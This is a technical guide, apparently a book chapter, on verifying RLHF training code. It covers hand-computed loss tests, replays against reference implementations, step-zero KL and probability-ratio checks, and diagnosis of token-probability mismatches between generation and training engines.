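A test of loss aggregation needs at least two responses of different lengths. Suppose a two-token response has per-token losses of 1 and 3, and a four-token response has losses of 4, 4, 6 and 6. Averaging within each response gives 2 and 5, and the average of those is 3.5. Averaging over all six tokens gives 24/6 = 4. The engineer has to write down which value the code should return before running the test.

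Code can pass this test and still compute a different loss during training. Trainers often split a batch into smaller pieces to save memory and add up the gradients. If the code averages over tokens within each piece and then averages the pieces, the loss is 4 when both responses are in one piece and 3.5 when each has its own, so a setting that should affect only memory use also changes how much each token counts. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of recipes in TRL's documentation, notes that for one published method the token total covers a single piece rather than the whole accumulated batch. Running the same batch in pieces of different sizes and comparing the gradients exposes this problem.

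The shape of an array can cause a similar error. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) is a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for a whole response, so its loss array has one column, while the mask has one column per token. PyTorch stretches the loss array to match the mask without raising an error. Verma reports from TRL's issue tracker (issue 3823) that two of the library's loss types then multiply each response's advantage by its token count, so longer responses count for more. For example, if two responses have 2 and 4 tokens and losses of 2 and 5, the stretched array sums to 2·2 + 4·5 = 24. Dividing by six tokens gives 4, but the correct GSPO loss is 3.5. Verma's fix is to set the loss type to "grpo", as Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO also does. If the two responses were the same length, both settings would give the same answer.

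### Replaying recorded data

Tests with hand-computed answers cover only the cases someone thought to test. A trusted implementation can supply the expected answers for everything else. Wen and colleagues first detected 29 of their 32 silent problems by checking against a trusted reference.

Two RLHF programs that each sample their own responses will produce different results even if both are correct, because their random number generators differ. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code in PyTorch in 2023, they removed this source of variation by saving the prompts, responses and rewards from the original TensorFlow program and feeding them to their own code. They then compared the two programs' metrics for the first two epochs of training. The reproduction used one minibatch per batch, so the order of the shuffled responses could not affect the result.

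A comparison like this works best in stages, starting with the model's raw outputs (logits), because the first quantity that differs is closest to the bug. On a short test sequence with padding, Huang and colleagues matched OpenAI's logits to about four decimal places (−111.3040 in both programs, for example). To get this match, they had to pass in position indices that skip the padding. Passing the same indices to the text-generation function made generation collapse, because that function already computes them. Comparing logits alone would not have revealed this problem.

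The metrics after the updates differed much more. In the table, the clip fraction is the share of tokens on which PPO's limit takes effect.

| Metric | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update KL | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Clip fraction | 0.0046 | 0.0202 | 0.0052 |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
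| Variance of the change in log-probability | 0.00072 | 0.00467 | 0.00073 |

The cause was the position of epsilon in the Adam optimiser. Adam keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and a running average *v* of its square. Both start at zero and are too small at first, so at step *t* Adam divides them by 1 − β₁ᵗ and 1 − β₂ᵗ to get the corrected values m̂ and v̂. With a learning rate of α, PyTorch then moves each weight by

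α·m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) = α·m̂·√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε·√(1 − β₂ᵗ))

and TensorFlow moves it by

α·m̂·√(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (√v + ε)

The only difference is that PyTorch's epsilon has an extra factor of √(1 − β₂ᵗ). With the usual β₂ of 0.999, this factor is about 0.03 at the first step, 0.31 at step 100 and 0.80 at step 1,000.

The placement of ε matters more when the gradient is small. With ε at 0.00001, a weight whose first gradient is 0.01 moves by 0.999α in PyTorch and 0.969α in TensorFlow. If the gradient is 0.00001, the weight moves by 0.5α in PyTorch and 0.03α in TensorFlow, a sixteenfold difference. Hugging Face's PPO trainer now sets ε to 0.00000001 by default, so the same differences appear only at gradients a thousand times smaller.

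Huang and colleagues confirmed the explanation by writing a version of Adam for PyTorch with epsilon in TensorFlow's position. The update KL then agreed with OpenAI's to within 1%. The clip fraction still differed by 14%, but this may be a difference of only one token. The three clip fractions equal 7/1536, 31/1536 and 8/1536, so the numerators would be counts of clipped tokens if the code computed the fractions over 64 responses of 24 tokens each. A percentage tolerance suits an average over many tokens, but for rare events it is more useful to compare the counts.

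A comparison of learning curves might have missed the optimiser difference. Huang and colleagues found that the small GPT-2 model performed about the same with either version of Adam. With GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused larger spikes in reward and reference KL. In one random seed, the KL reached 17.5, although the adaptive penalty's target was 6.

Whitening also gives different results in the two frameworks because TensorFlow's variance function divides the sum of squared deviations by *n*, while PyTorch's divides by *n* − 1 by default. For nine rewards from 1.2 to 2.0, Huang and colleagues got variances of 0.0667 and 0.0750. OpenAI's code rescales rewards and then adds their mean back, so the first reward became 0.051 with one variance and 0.139 with the other. A reader of their article suggested dividing by PyTorch's `rsqrt` instead of multiplying by it. Since `rsqrt` already returns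 one over the square root, this change would multiply by the standard deviation. Testing it on the same nine rewards would reveal the error, because the first reward would become about 1.50 instead of 0.051.

GRPO computes a standard deviation over a handful of responses, so it matters whether the code divides by *n* or by *n* − 1, a choice that makes almost no difference over a batch of thousands of tokens. Lambert's formula for GRPO divides by the group size, while the PyTorch call in the accompanying code divides by the group size minus one. With four responses per prompt, the code's advantages are 13% smaller than the formula's. Adam mostly cancels a change that scales every gradient equally, but this change doesn't scale GRPO's KL penalty, which is a separate term in the loss. The penalty therefore becomes about 15% stronger relative to the reward.

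A replay doesn't test the parts of the system whose output it replaces with a recording. Huang and colleagues' recording contained the responses and the rewards, so the replay would not have caught faults in sampling or in the reward model.

### Whole runs with a known result

An engineer can test the entire loop by replacing the reward model with a toy reward whose best policy is known exactly, and checking that training finds that policy. A run that merely finishes is weaker evidence. For example, Hugging Face's documentation for its PPO trainer includes a run with a plain pretrained model in place of the reward model, and describes it only as a way to make sure the trainer can run.

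The simplest test with a toy reward limits responses to one token and gives a reward of 1 for a chosen token and 0 for any other. The KL-penalized objective is highest when r − β·log(π/π_ref) is the same for every possible response, so training should multiply the odds of the chosen token by e^(1/β). If the reference model gives that token a probability of 1% and β is 0.2, its odds should rise from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, which is a probability of about 60%.

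This test checks the KL penalty as well as whether the reward goes up. Without the penalty, the policy would approach 100%, and if the code applied the penalty twice, it would settle at about 11%. The prediction holds for PPO with the penalty inside the reward. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but does not scale the penalty, which changes their relative weight and therefore the expected percentage.

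One-token responses cannot reveal errors in masking or reward placement. The next toy reward should favor a chosen token at the tenth position, which tests whether the code assigns credit to the right position. Another should favor responses of exactly twenty tokens, which tests how the code handles EOS.

The next step is to test the code on real tasks. Huang and colleagues trained policies to continue text in a positive or a descriptive style, and their learning curves were nearly identical to those from OpenAI's code. The comparison was not exact, because part of OpenAI's data had been lost or corrupted and Huang and colleagues substituted similar datasets. The original program also ran only on machines with eight V100 GPUs of 32 gigabytes each.

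*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes only a partial attempt to reproduce OpenAI's summarisation results, because training was brittle and one run took almost four days at $31.21 an hour, or about $3,000. The reward went up, but the "smart copier" behaviour that Ziegler and colleagues had reported was hard to reproduce, and the sample outputs showed that the policy had overfitted. The rising reward therefore did not prove that the two programs had learned the same behaviour.

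Several seeds are necessary because one pair of curves can agree or differ by luck. With five runs of each program and a standard deviation of *s* between seeds, the average results must differ by about 1.5*s* to reach the usual 5% level of significance. A bug that worsens the average result by less than that will often go undetected. Comparison with clean runs also missed most faults in Gou and Lu's control-task experiments.

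An engineer who can't run the reference program can compare against published results. Hugging Face trained a one-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summarisation task for a million episodes. GPT-4o mini, as judge, preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the starting model's. Hugging Face calls this a good sign that PPO training works as intended. The result rules out a run that learned nothing, but not a bug that lowered the score by a few percentage points, since no one knows what a flawless run would have scored. The documentation also gives the full settings and a command for plotting sixteen logged quantities, including the reference KL and the number of EOS tokens. Matching all of these is a stricter test than matching the final percentage.

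### A bug that only a specification revealed

A published formula can also serve as the reference. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in TRL's GRPO code that a contributor found by comparing the code with the DeepSeek-V3 specification. Bajaj identifies the fix as TRL pull request 6594.

The bug was in a correction to the KL penalty. After the first update on a batch, the current policy differs from the one that generated the responses, so an average over those responses gives a biased estimate of the current policy's KL. Multiplying each token's estimate by that token's probability ratio corrects for this. When a user selected sequence-level ratios, as GSPO requires, TRL also used the single ratio for the whole response in this correction. Bajaj reports that training loss fell and rewards rose as expected in affected runs.

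Bajaj writes the ratio with the reference model in the denominator and describes the faulty value as an ordinary average. Hugging Face puts the old policy in the denominator of both kinds of ratio and defines the sequence-level ratio as a geometric mean. The old policy is the right denominator for this kind of correction because it generated the responses.

A test with two tokens would have caught the bug. Suppose the tokens have probability ratios of 2 and 0.5, and KL estimates of 0.1 and 0.4. The correct total is 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40. The faulty code returns 0.50 because it uses the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1. Using the arithmetic mean, 1.25, would give 0.625. If both ratios were 1, as they are before the first update, all three versions would return 0.50.

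Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed the error without an outside specification. That seems right for loss and reward curves. The two-token test needs the correct formula too, but it runs in milliseconds and would also catch the bug if a later version reintroduced it.

The practical damage is unclear. Bajaj does not measure how much the bug changed any trained model, and says the number of affected runs is unknown. The bug also affects only runs that use a KL penalty. Hugging Face's recipe for GSPO sets the KL coefficient β to zero, so runs that followed it would not have been affected.

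### How far to trust the reference

Matching a reference implementation is useful evidence only to the extent that the reference is correct, and working implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) compared five implementations of PPO on 56 games. Three reached superhuman performance in half of their trials, and the other two did so in less than 15%. Even the three better implementations differed significantly in nine games. An engineer who chose one of the weaker two as the reference could match it perfectly and still have a poor trainer. The study tested game-playing agents, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models. It is worth checking that the reference reproduces a published result before comparing other code against it.

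A good reference implementation can contain errors too. In OpenAI's 2019 code, the eight GPU processes use different random seeds for sampling but the same seed to shuffle the dataset, which Huang and colleagues believe is a bug. A faithful copy would reproduce this behavior and pass every comparison with the original.

Written specifications have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarisation leaves out a square root in the formula for the reward head's initial weights. For a network 1,600 units wide, anyone who followed the paper instead of the code would start with weights about 40 times too small.

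Two programs can also share a bug because they share an origin. TRL's PPO trainer follows Huang and colleagues' 2024 implementation, and its benchmark uses their starting model and reward model. A mistake in the common design could therefore be present in both programs even if their results match. For this reason, *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), which compares the learning trajectories of separately written fine-tuning programs, does not treat "independent implementation" as a single property. It asks whether differences in how the underlying software behaves expose faults that separately written code alone does not.

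The Adam case suggests that they can. Two teams writing separate trainers in PyTorch would both have called PyTorch's Adam, and their update KLs would have agreed. Huang and colleagues saw the difference because the original ran on TensorFlow. Using a second framework takes a lot of work, but running one program in two ways provides some of the benefit. *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* cites earlier work that compared training on several devices with training on one. For an RLHF trainer, this comparison would catch errors in how the devices combine their losses, but not a wrong formula that runs on all of them.

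The last difficulty is choosing tolerances, because correct code gives slightly different results on different hardware and in different number formats. A serious bug can also barely change an average. If the mask leaves out the EOS token of a 53-token response, the token count changes by less than 2%, and a 5% tolerance on the loss might well let the bug pass. The policy would then get no direct training on when to stop. Whole-number quantities, such as the count of unmasked tokens and the position of the score, aren't rounded and should match exactly. For the others, an engineer can run the same batch through the reference on two machines or in two number formats, and set the tolerance just above the differences between the results.

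## Checks at step zero: a KL of zero and a probability ratio of one

The known-answer tests use inputs an engineer has prepared. The first batch of the real run provides two more known answers for the actual model, prompts and hardware: the KL should be zero and the probability ratio should be one. Both apply at step zero, before the optimiser has changed the policy.

### Two identities on the first batch

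Most runs start with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model. Every token in every response then satisfies

log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) = 0

At step zero, the reference KL is zero, so the total reward equals the reward model's score. In the logs of Hugging Face's PPO trainer, `objective/kl` and `objective/non_score_reward` should be 0, and `objective/rlhf_reward` should match `objective/scores`.

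The policy at step zero is also the model that wrote the responses, so for every token

ρₜ = exp( log π − log π_old ) = e⁰ = 1

On the first minibatch of the first pass, every probability ratio should be one, so the clip fraction and the update KL should both be zero. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) recommends checking the ratio at this point. A ratio other than one means that the program has not reproduced the rollout probabilities. To reproduce them, a language-model trainer needs the same weights, tokens, padding mask, position indices and temperature.

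The earlier three-token example from Huang and colleagues shows both identities. At step zero the policy and the reference model give the tokens the same log-probabilities (−3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690), so all three differences are zero. After one update the differences are −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. Because the old policy and the reference model are identical on the first batch, these are also the logarithms of the probability ratios, which are 0.72, 0.96 and 1.89. With ε at 0.2, two of the three ratios are already outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2.

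### When the identities should not hold

Some runs deliberately use a reference model that differs from the starting policy. For example, an engineer might continue training from an earlier round of reinforcement learning but keep measuring drift from the original fine-tuned model. The reference KL then starts above zero, but the probability ratios should still be one.

When a run resumes from a checkpoint, its reference KL should continue from roughly the level it had reached there, so a value of zero is a warning sign. Hugging Face's PPO trainer copies the policy to use as the reference model if the engineer doesn't supply one. If someone loads a half-trained checkpoint as the policy and leaves `ref_model` empty, that checkpoint becomes the new reference, and the KL penalty no longer counts the earlier drift from the original reference.

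The ratio should be one only for data that the trainer processes before its first optimiser step. Lambert points out that the policy has already changed by the later minibatches, even if the trainer makes a single pass over the batch. Huang and colleagues' Reddit run used one minibatch and four passes, so the ratios should be one on the first pass but not on the other three. If a trainer averages the clip fraction over all passes, the first logged value can be above zero in a healthy run.

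One solution is to log the first minibatch separately. Another is to do a short run with the learning rate set to zero. The weights then never change, so the KL should be zero and the ratio one for every token in every minibatch, and the run can cover many more prompts than the first batch does. In some trainers, the run also needs a KL coefficient above zero. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, for example, logs the reference KL only if the coefficient is nonzero, and the default is zero.

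### Maximum deviations and tolerances

The average ratio is a poor test. Averaged over tokens sampled from the old policy, the expected ratio is

Σ π_old(y) · π(y) / π_old(y) = Σ π(y) = 1

however far the new policy has moved. In Huang and colleagues' replay with PyTorch's Adam, the average ratio was 1.011, although single ratios ranged from 0.40 to 1.81. Differences in log-probability can also cancel, since some are positive and others negative.

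The largest absolute difference in log-probability over all response tokens, logged with the token where it occurs, is more informative than the mean absolute difference. The mean is useful but can hide a local fault. If the log-probability of only the last token in each 53-token response shifts by 0.5, the mean is 0.009, which looks like rounding error.

The average ratio at the first step can be very close to one even when there is a bug. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes a case in a trainer for image-generating diffusion models where the average was 0.99996 but the clip fraction was about 12%. The clip range was presumably much narrower than 0.2, since such small deviations reached it. The software computed log-probabilities from 32-bit numbers but stored those numbers in bfloat16, so the trainer later recomputed the log-probabilities from rounded values. All the clipping was on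 the lower side. Harmless rounding noise should push ratios up about as often as down, so one-sided clipping is a reason to look for a bug.

The right tolerance depends on how the two passes differ. If they use the same software, weights and batch layout, their results should match exactly. vLLM's *Debugging*, a guide to the vime training framework, sets this standard for the policy and reference log-probabilities at the first step. When these differ, the usual cause in vime is a GPU routine that gives slightly different results each time it runs, and switching to another attention routine can fix it.

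The checks need a looser tolerance if the passes use different number formats and one is low-precision. Rounded to bfloat16, the three reference log-probabilities in the example become −3.3281, −5.0000 and −3.8750, which differ from the 32-bit values by up to 0.007 even though nothing is wrong. Rounding the model's logits can cause larger errors. GPT-2's logits in Huang and colleagues' padding example are around −111, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.5 apart. Two of them, −111.3040 and −110.9447, round to −111.5 and −111.0, which widens the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.50.

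With ε at 0.2, a rise of 0.18 in log-probability reaches the upper limit, so rounding alone can cause clipping. *Defeating the trainer-generator*, a technical article on bfloat16 errors in GRPO, calls this "phantom clipping", which removes the gradient for tokens whose probability has not really changed.

An engineer can measure the tolerance by scoring the same sequences twice with the same weights, changing only what will differ in the real run, such as the batch size or the amount of padding. The largest difference between the two passes shows how much numerical noise to expect. Dropout must be off, or its noise will inflate the tolerance.

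If the noise looks suspiciously large, the next step is to run a few responses through both passes entirely in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding errors should shrink by a factor of thousands, while a wrong checkpoint or mask will produce about the same difference as before.

### Causes of a failed check

The reference check compares the old log-probabilities from the rollout with the reference model's, and the ratio check compares the old log-probabilities with those the trainer recomputes during the update. Knowing which check failed therefore helps locate the error.

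| Fault | Reference differences | Ratios | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout on during the update only | Zero | Scattered around 1 | Repeat the update pass; the values change |
| Wrong positions or padding in the reference pass | Not zero | 1 | Score one response alone, then in a padded batch |
| Wrong positions or padding in the update pass | Zero | Not 1 | The same |
| Wrong reference checkpoint | Not zero, positive on average | 1 | Compare the two models' weights |
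| New adapter left on in the reference pass | Zero, and still zero later | 1 | Repeat the check after an update |
| Reference model in a different number format | Small but not zero | 1 | Repeat in 32-bit arithmetic |

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training, so a model's log-probabilities for the same text change from one pass to the next. Huang and colleagues turned it off for this reason, warning that it makes the KL penalty unreliable and moves the first ratios away from one. The error is easy to introduce because PyTorch code usually generates responses in evaluation mode, which disables dropout, and then switches to training mode for the update. Setting the dropout rate to zero in the model's configuration disables it in training mode too.

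Position errors come from padding. If a sequence has two padding tokens on the left and four real tokens, the real tokens should have positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, but a pass that counts the padding gives them positions 2 to 5. The longest prompt in a batch has no padding, so its tokens should show no deviation, and a plot of deviation against the number of padding tokens shows the pattern clearly. The size of the error depends on the model. GPT-2 learned a separate embedding for each position, so a shift changes its predictions. Many newer models use rotary embeddings, which depend on the distance between tokens, so shifting the whole sequence by two places makes no difference beyond rounding. Counting padding between the prompt and the response still affects these models because it changes the distance between tokens.

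verl-omni describes another bug with rotary embeddings, in which one library calculated them from the number of real tokens (200 in the example) and another from the padded width (1,058). The update KL was too high from the first step.

If the reference model is the wrong checkpoint, the probability ratios are unaffected because they don't depend on the reference model. The average log-probability difference between the policy and the reference model is positive because the policy generated the responses and tends to give them a higher probability than another model does. Comparing checksums of the two models' weights will confirm the diagnosis, provided the weights are in the same number format.

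When a run trains an adapter, a KL of zero at step zero does not rule out a bug in the reference computation. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen. To save memory, the trainer can use one model as both policy and reference, switching the adapter off to compute reference log-probabilities. In LoRA, the most common method, one of the adapter's two matrices starts at zero, so a new adapter has no effect on the output. The reference differences are therefore zero at step zero even if the code fails to switch the adapter off. With that bug, they stay at zero throughout the run and the KL penalty never has any effect.

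The opposite error does show up at step zero. If the fine-tuning stage also used an adapter and reinforcement learning continues to train it, switching the adapter off gives the original pretrained model, not the fine-tuned one that should serve as the reference. Hugging Face's PPO trainer has separate settings for the policy and reference adapters, so an engineer can avoid this by loading the fine-tuned adapter twice and training only one copy.

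LoRA can also hide dropout from the ratio check. Adapters often have their own dropout setting, but it has no effect while the adapter's output is still zero. The ratios are therefore exactly one on the first batch and may be wrong from the second. Repeating the check on the first minibatch of later batches catches this.

Saving the first batch to disk makes all these comparisons easier. The vime framework can store its rollouts and later feed them to the trainer without starting the generation software, so two runs differ only in the setting under test.

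### Errors that cancel

Both checks compare two computations, so they miss an error that affects both equally. In the earlier A, B, C example, code that omits the shift between outputs and tokens gives the response a log-probability of −3.51 instead of the correct −1.05. If every pass uses this same function, the measured KL is still 0 and the ratio is still 1.

Missing temperature scaling is a more common case. To sample at temperature T, the generation code divides the logits by T before the softmax, and the training code must do the same. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 0.81 and 0.19 at a temperature of 0.7, and 0.73 and 0.27 without scaling. If the stored log-probabilities include the scaling and the recomputed ones don't, the ratios are 0.91 and 1.39, and the check fails. If both omit it, the ratios are one and the check passes, even though neither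 set of probabilities matches the distribution that produced the responses.

In an informal test, Huang and colleagues found that KL rose faster than expected and performance deteriorated when they did not divide the logits by the sampling temperature. This may be partly because the KL penalty was weaker. At a temperature of 0.7, a change in the logits shifts the log-odds between two tokens by 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as much as it would without scaling, so unscaled log-probabilities understate how far the sampling distribution has moved.

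Comparing the average of −log p over the sampled tokens with the policy's entropy can reveal both of these errors. A distribution's entropy equals the average of −log p over tokens sampled from it, and the code can compute it separately from the probabilities of all possible tokens. In the two-token example, both values are 0.491 if the code applies the temperature. If it doesn't, the entropy is 0.582 but the sampled average is 0.507. A missing shift usually makes the sampled average far too high. With thousands of response tokens, these gaps should be well above the sampling noise.

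The entropy comparison doesn't catch a bad prompt template, because the policy samples from the same faulty prompt that the trainer scores. The average negative log-probability may reveal the problem. According to the vLLM guide, if this average is slightly above the loss from supervised fine-tuning, for example 0.8 for an instruction-tuned model, the prompts may not match the template the model learned. Much larger values suggest a faulty training configuration. These thresholds are rough, since open-ended writing naturally gives lower probabilities than arithmetic does. A high value is a reason to decode a few prompts and read them, including the special tokens.

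Neither identity involves the reward, so both checks would have passed despite the sign error in OpenAI's 2019 run. They would also pass with a score at the wrong token or an error in the advantages.

In some trainers the ratio check cannot fail. By default, Hugging Face's GRPO trainer makes only one update per batch. The loss then divides each token's probability by a copy of itself with the gradient switched off, so the ratio is always one, even with dropout on. The gradient is still correct, because the derivative of π divided by a constant copy of π is the derivative of log π.

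A weaker version of this problem arises when the trainer recomputes the old log-probabilities instead of using those from the generation software. A ratio of one then shows only that the trainer's two calculations match. The trainer and the generation software can still assign the same sequence different probabilities, as *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) notes.

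### The second-step check

After the first update, the KL should no longer be zero and the probability ratios should no longer all be one. To test this, an engineer can keep the first batch, take one optimiser step, recompute the log-probabilities and compare them with the stored ones. If the ratios are still exactly one, the engineer can next check whether the weights changed.

If the weights haven't changed, the learning rate may be zero because a warm-up schedule starts there, in which case the test should run one step later. The optimiser may also hold the wrong list of parameters, or the weights may be frozen. Rounding can also erase the update. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000003, and Adam's first step moves most weights by about that amount. Near 0.02, bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight of that size would round back to its old value. Only weights smaller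 than about 0.001 could move. Mixed-precision training avoids the problem by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

If the weights did change, the trainer is probably reading old log-probabilities. Lambert's list of silent bugs includes using stored log-probabilities as the current ones, which keeps the ratio near one, so clipping never takes effect. Because the stored values carry no gradient, the policy loss has no effect either. With PPO, the backward pass can still run and train the value model, because the value model's loss has a gradient.

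Trainers that make one update per batch need a different test, because their logged ratio is always one. The reference KL on the second batch should differ from its step-zero value by more than numerical noise. This check also catches an adapter left on during the reference pass.

The second step can also test the direction of the update. The average of each token's advantage times its change in log-probability should be positive, since tokens with positive advantages should tend to become more likely. A negative average after a small step points to a sign error in the loss. The test can't detect a flipped reward, because the advantages would be flipped too.

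In the Hugging Face forum post *PPO Training does not improve SFT model outputs*, a user reported identical evaluation results before and after PPO on a 7B model with a LoRA adapter, including an exact-match score of 0.0428571 and a ROUGE-1 score of 0.657684. A model with different weights would almost certainly have given at least one different answer. The update may have done nothing, or the evaluation script may have loaded the old adapter. Comparing log-probabilities after one step would have distinguished between these explanations within minutes.

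### A loss of zero at the first step

With whitened advantages, the policy loss normally starts at zero, so a zero at this step is not by itself a sign of failure. The gradient can still be nonzero. For two one-token responses with advantages of +1 and −1, the loss is −(ρ₁ − ρ₂)/2. This is 0 when both ratios are one, but its derivatives with respect to ρ₁ and ρ₂ are −½ and +½, so the update makes the first response more likely and the second less likely.

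GRPO's loss at step zero depends on how the code averages over tokens. Suppose one response has an advantage of +1 and 10 tokens, and another has an advantage of −1 and 30 tokens. Averaging within each response first gives a loss of 0. Averaging over all 40 tokens gives −(10 − 30)/40 = 0.5, because the worse response is longer. Each result is correct for its averaging method. The KL term is zero in both cases, and with Hugging Face's estimator its gradient is zero too. In PPO, only the policy part of the loss should be zero, since the value model has its own loss.

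A zero loss can also mean that there is nothing to learn from. This happens when the completion mask is all zeros, or when the responses within each group all have the same score. A chapter on GRPO from the publisher Manning gives the example of a task on which every response is correct. The average advantage is near zero even in a working run, but the standard deviation of the advantages and the gradient norm (often logged as `grad_norm`) should both be above zero. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer also logs the share of responses whose group has no spread in reward, as `frac_reward_zero_std`.

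In *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a forum thread from 2025, a user posted a log with a loss of 0.0 on every line and asked whether the model had been trained. The gradient norm was between about 0.06 and 0.12, and the rewards varied. A reply explained that the advantages summed to zero, so only the KL term remained in the loss. With a coefficient of 0.04 and a KL of 0.00055, that term is 0.000022, close to the average loss of 0.0000217 printed at the end. A log rounded to four decimal places would show it as 0.0.

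The reply concluded that the model was definitely training. The loss was normal, but the average reward fell from 1.71 over the first 25 steps to 1.62 over the last 25. The KL was already 0.00043 in the first five steps and had reached only 0.00055 by the end, about 240 steps later. With this estimator, a KL of 0.0005 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.03 in a token's log-probability, which bfloat16 rounding could produce without any learning. The KL at step zero would have shown how much of the 0.00055 came from rounding.

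## Comparing token probabilities from the generation and training engines

Most large runs use an inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, to generate the responses, and a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, to compute the gradients and the probabilities of those same tokens. If the two engines give the same tokens different probabilities under the same weights, the run has an engine mismatch. The ratio check at step zero can pass even when a run has this mismatch.

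### Why one policy runs in two programs

A model generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Inference engines speed this up by storing intermediate results and processing many requests together. The trainer receives finished responses, so it can process all their tokens at once, but it must also keep the values it needs to compute gradients. The faster generation justifies running a separate program for it. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports a run on eight H100 GPUs in which generation took 591 of the 1,225 seconds in an average step, even with vLLM.

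The generation and training engines implement the same formulas, but they add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. A language model sums thousands of products in every layer, so small differences accumulate.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same weights into vLLM and FSDP and found that vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 while FSDP gave them a probability of 0. In a run with this mismatch, the trainer updates the policy on responses sampled from a slightly different policy.

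The basic measurement is the difference for one token,

δₜ = log π_train(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_gen(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where both engines use the weights that wrote the response. A δ of 0.1 means that the trainer's probability is about 10% higher. Zhong and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-8B, in which the engines nearly agree on most words of a sentence beginning "The problem states". The inference engine continued with "that". The trainer preferred a colon and a line break, to which it gave a probability of 56%.

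### Recomputed and engine-supplied probabilities

To compute PPO's ratio, a trainer needs each token's probability under the old policy. It can recompute this probability before the first update or use the value the inference engine returned.

Suppose the inference engine sampled a token with probability 0.50 and the trainer gives it 0.35, so δ is −0.36. If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the policy ratio starts at 0.35/0.35 = 1. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, point out that this starting ratio is 1 however much the engines disagree. Clipping then limits how far the trainer's policy moves but doesn't correct the initial difference between the engines.

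With the generation engine's probability as the denominator, the first ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, which is outside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2. If the token has a negative advantage, clipping removes its gradient even though the weights haven't changed yet. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that even a deviation of 0.05 uses up a quarter of a clip range of 0.2. Jiang cites a report from the company Fireworks about a run in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run with identical arithmetic in both engines clipped no tokens and stayed stable.

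The ratio computed with the engine's probabilities reflects both the mismatch between the engines and the change in the policy. The trainer can separate the two by using three log-probabilities for each token: the inference engine's, the trainer's before the update, and the trainer's current one. The documentation for verl, a widely used training framework, describes these as coming from three distinct policies.

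### Scoring the same tokens in both engines

To run the test, the engineer copies the trainer's weights to the inference engine, generates a few hundred responses, and saves each sampled token's id and log-probability. The trainer then scores the same ids at the same temperature, before any optimiser step. The log should contain the mean and maximum of |δ| over response tokens, and the twenty or so tokens with the largest |δ|, each with its position, the preceding text and both probabilities.

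Repeating the test on the first minibatch of later batches takes one extra forward pass. Trainers that recompute old probabilities already run this pass. Some frameworks have the measurement built in. For example, the ms-swift setting `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true` logs it without changing the training, according to Swift's *Training Inference Mismatch*.

The maximum matters because a few tokens can cause most of the harm. Meituan's report on its multimodal model *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine and about 0.01 in the trainer, while the other tokens in the response differed by about 0.001. One such token, with a δ of −3.7, raises the average difference in a 1,000-token response only from 0.0010 to 0.0014. The LongCat team found that a single token like this often set off a collapse, because the rest of the response then continued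 from text the model should rarely have produced.

A list sorted by |δ| will contain mostly unlikely tokens, even if the engines disagree about all tokens equally. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain this with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). If the trainer's log-odds are higher by ε and its probability is p, then

π_train / π_gen = p + (1 − p)·e^ε

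With ε at 0.5, the ratio is 1.58 for a token with probability 0.10 but only 1.006 for one with probability 0.99. On a large model, the spread of ε changed by less than a factor of two between the most and least confident tokens. Sorting by ε as well as δ therefore gives confident tokens a fair chance of appearing on the list. (The calculation fails when a probability rounds to exactly 1.)

As a rough guide, Ke and colleagues found that the signed average of δ was between −0.0004 and −0.0007 for three models in BF16 (bfloat16). The average is usually negative because the inference engine more often samples tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the training engine does. The maximum |δ| is far larger. In a 1.7B model that Zhong and colleagues trained, it reached about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability.

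### Telling a bug from rounding

Different causes leave different patterns in δ.

| Cause | Pattern | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine has old weights | Small at first, larger after updates | Score the responses with earlier checkpoints; one fits much better |
| Engine runs without the adapter | Small at step zero if the adapter is new, then growing | Switch the adapter off in the trainer; δ shrinks |
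| Trainer omits a sampling temperature below 1 | Negative on likely tokens, positive on unlikely ones | Rescore at several temperatures |
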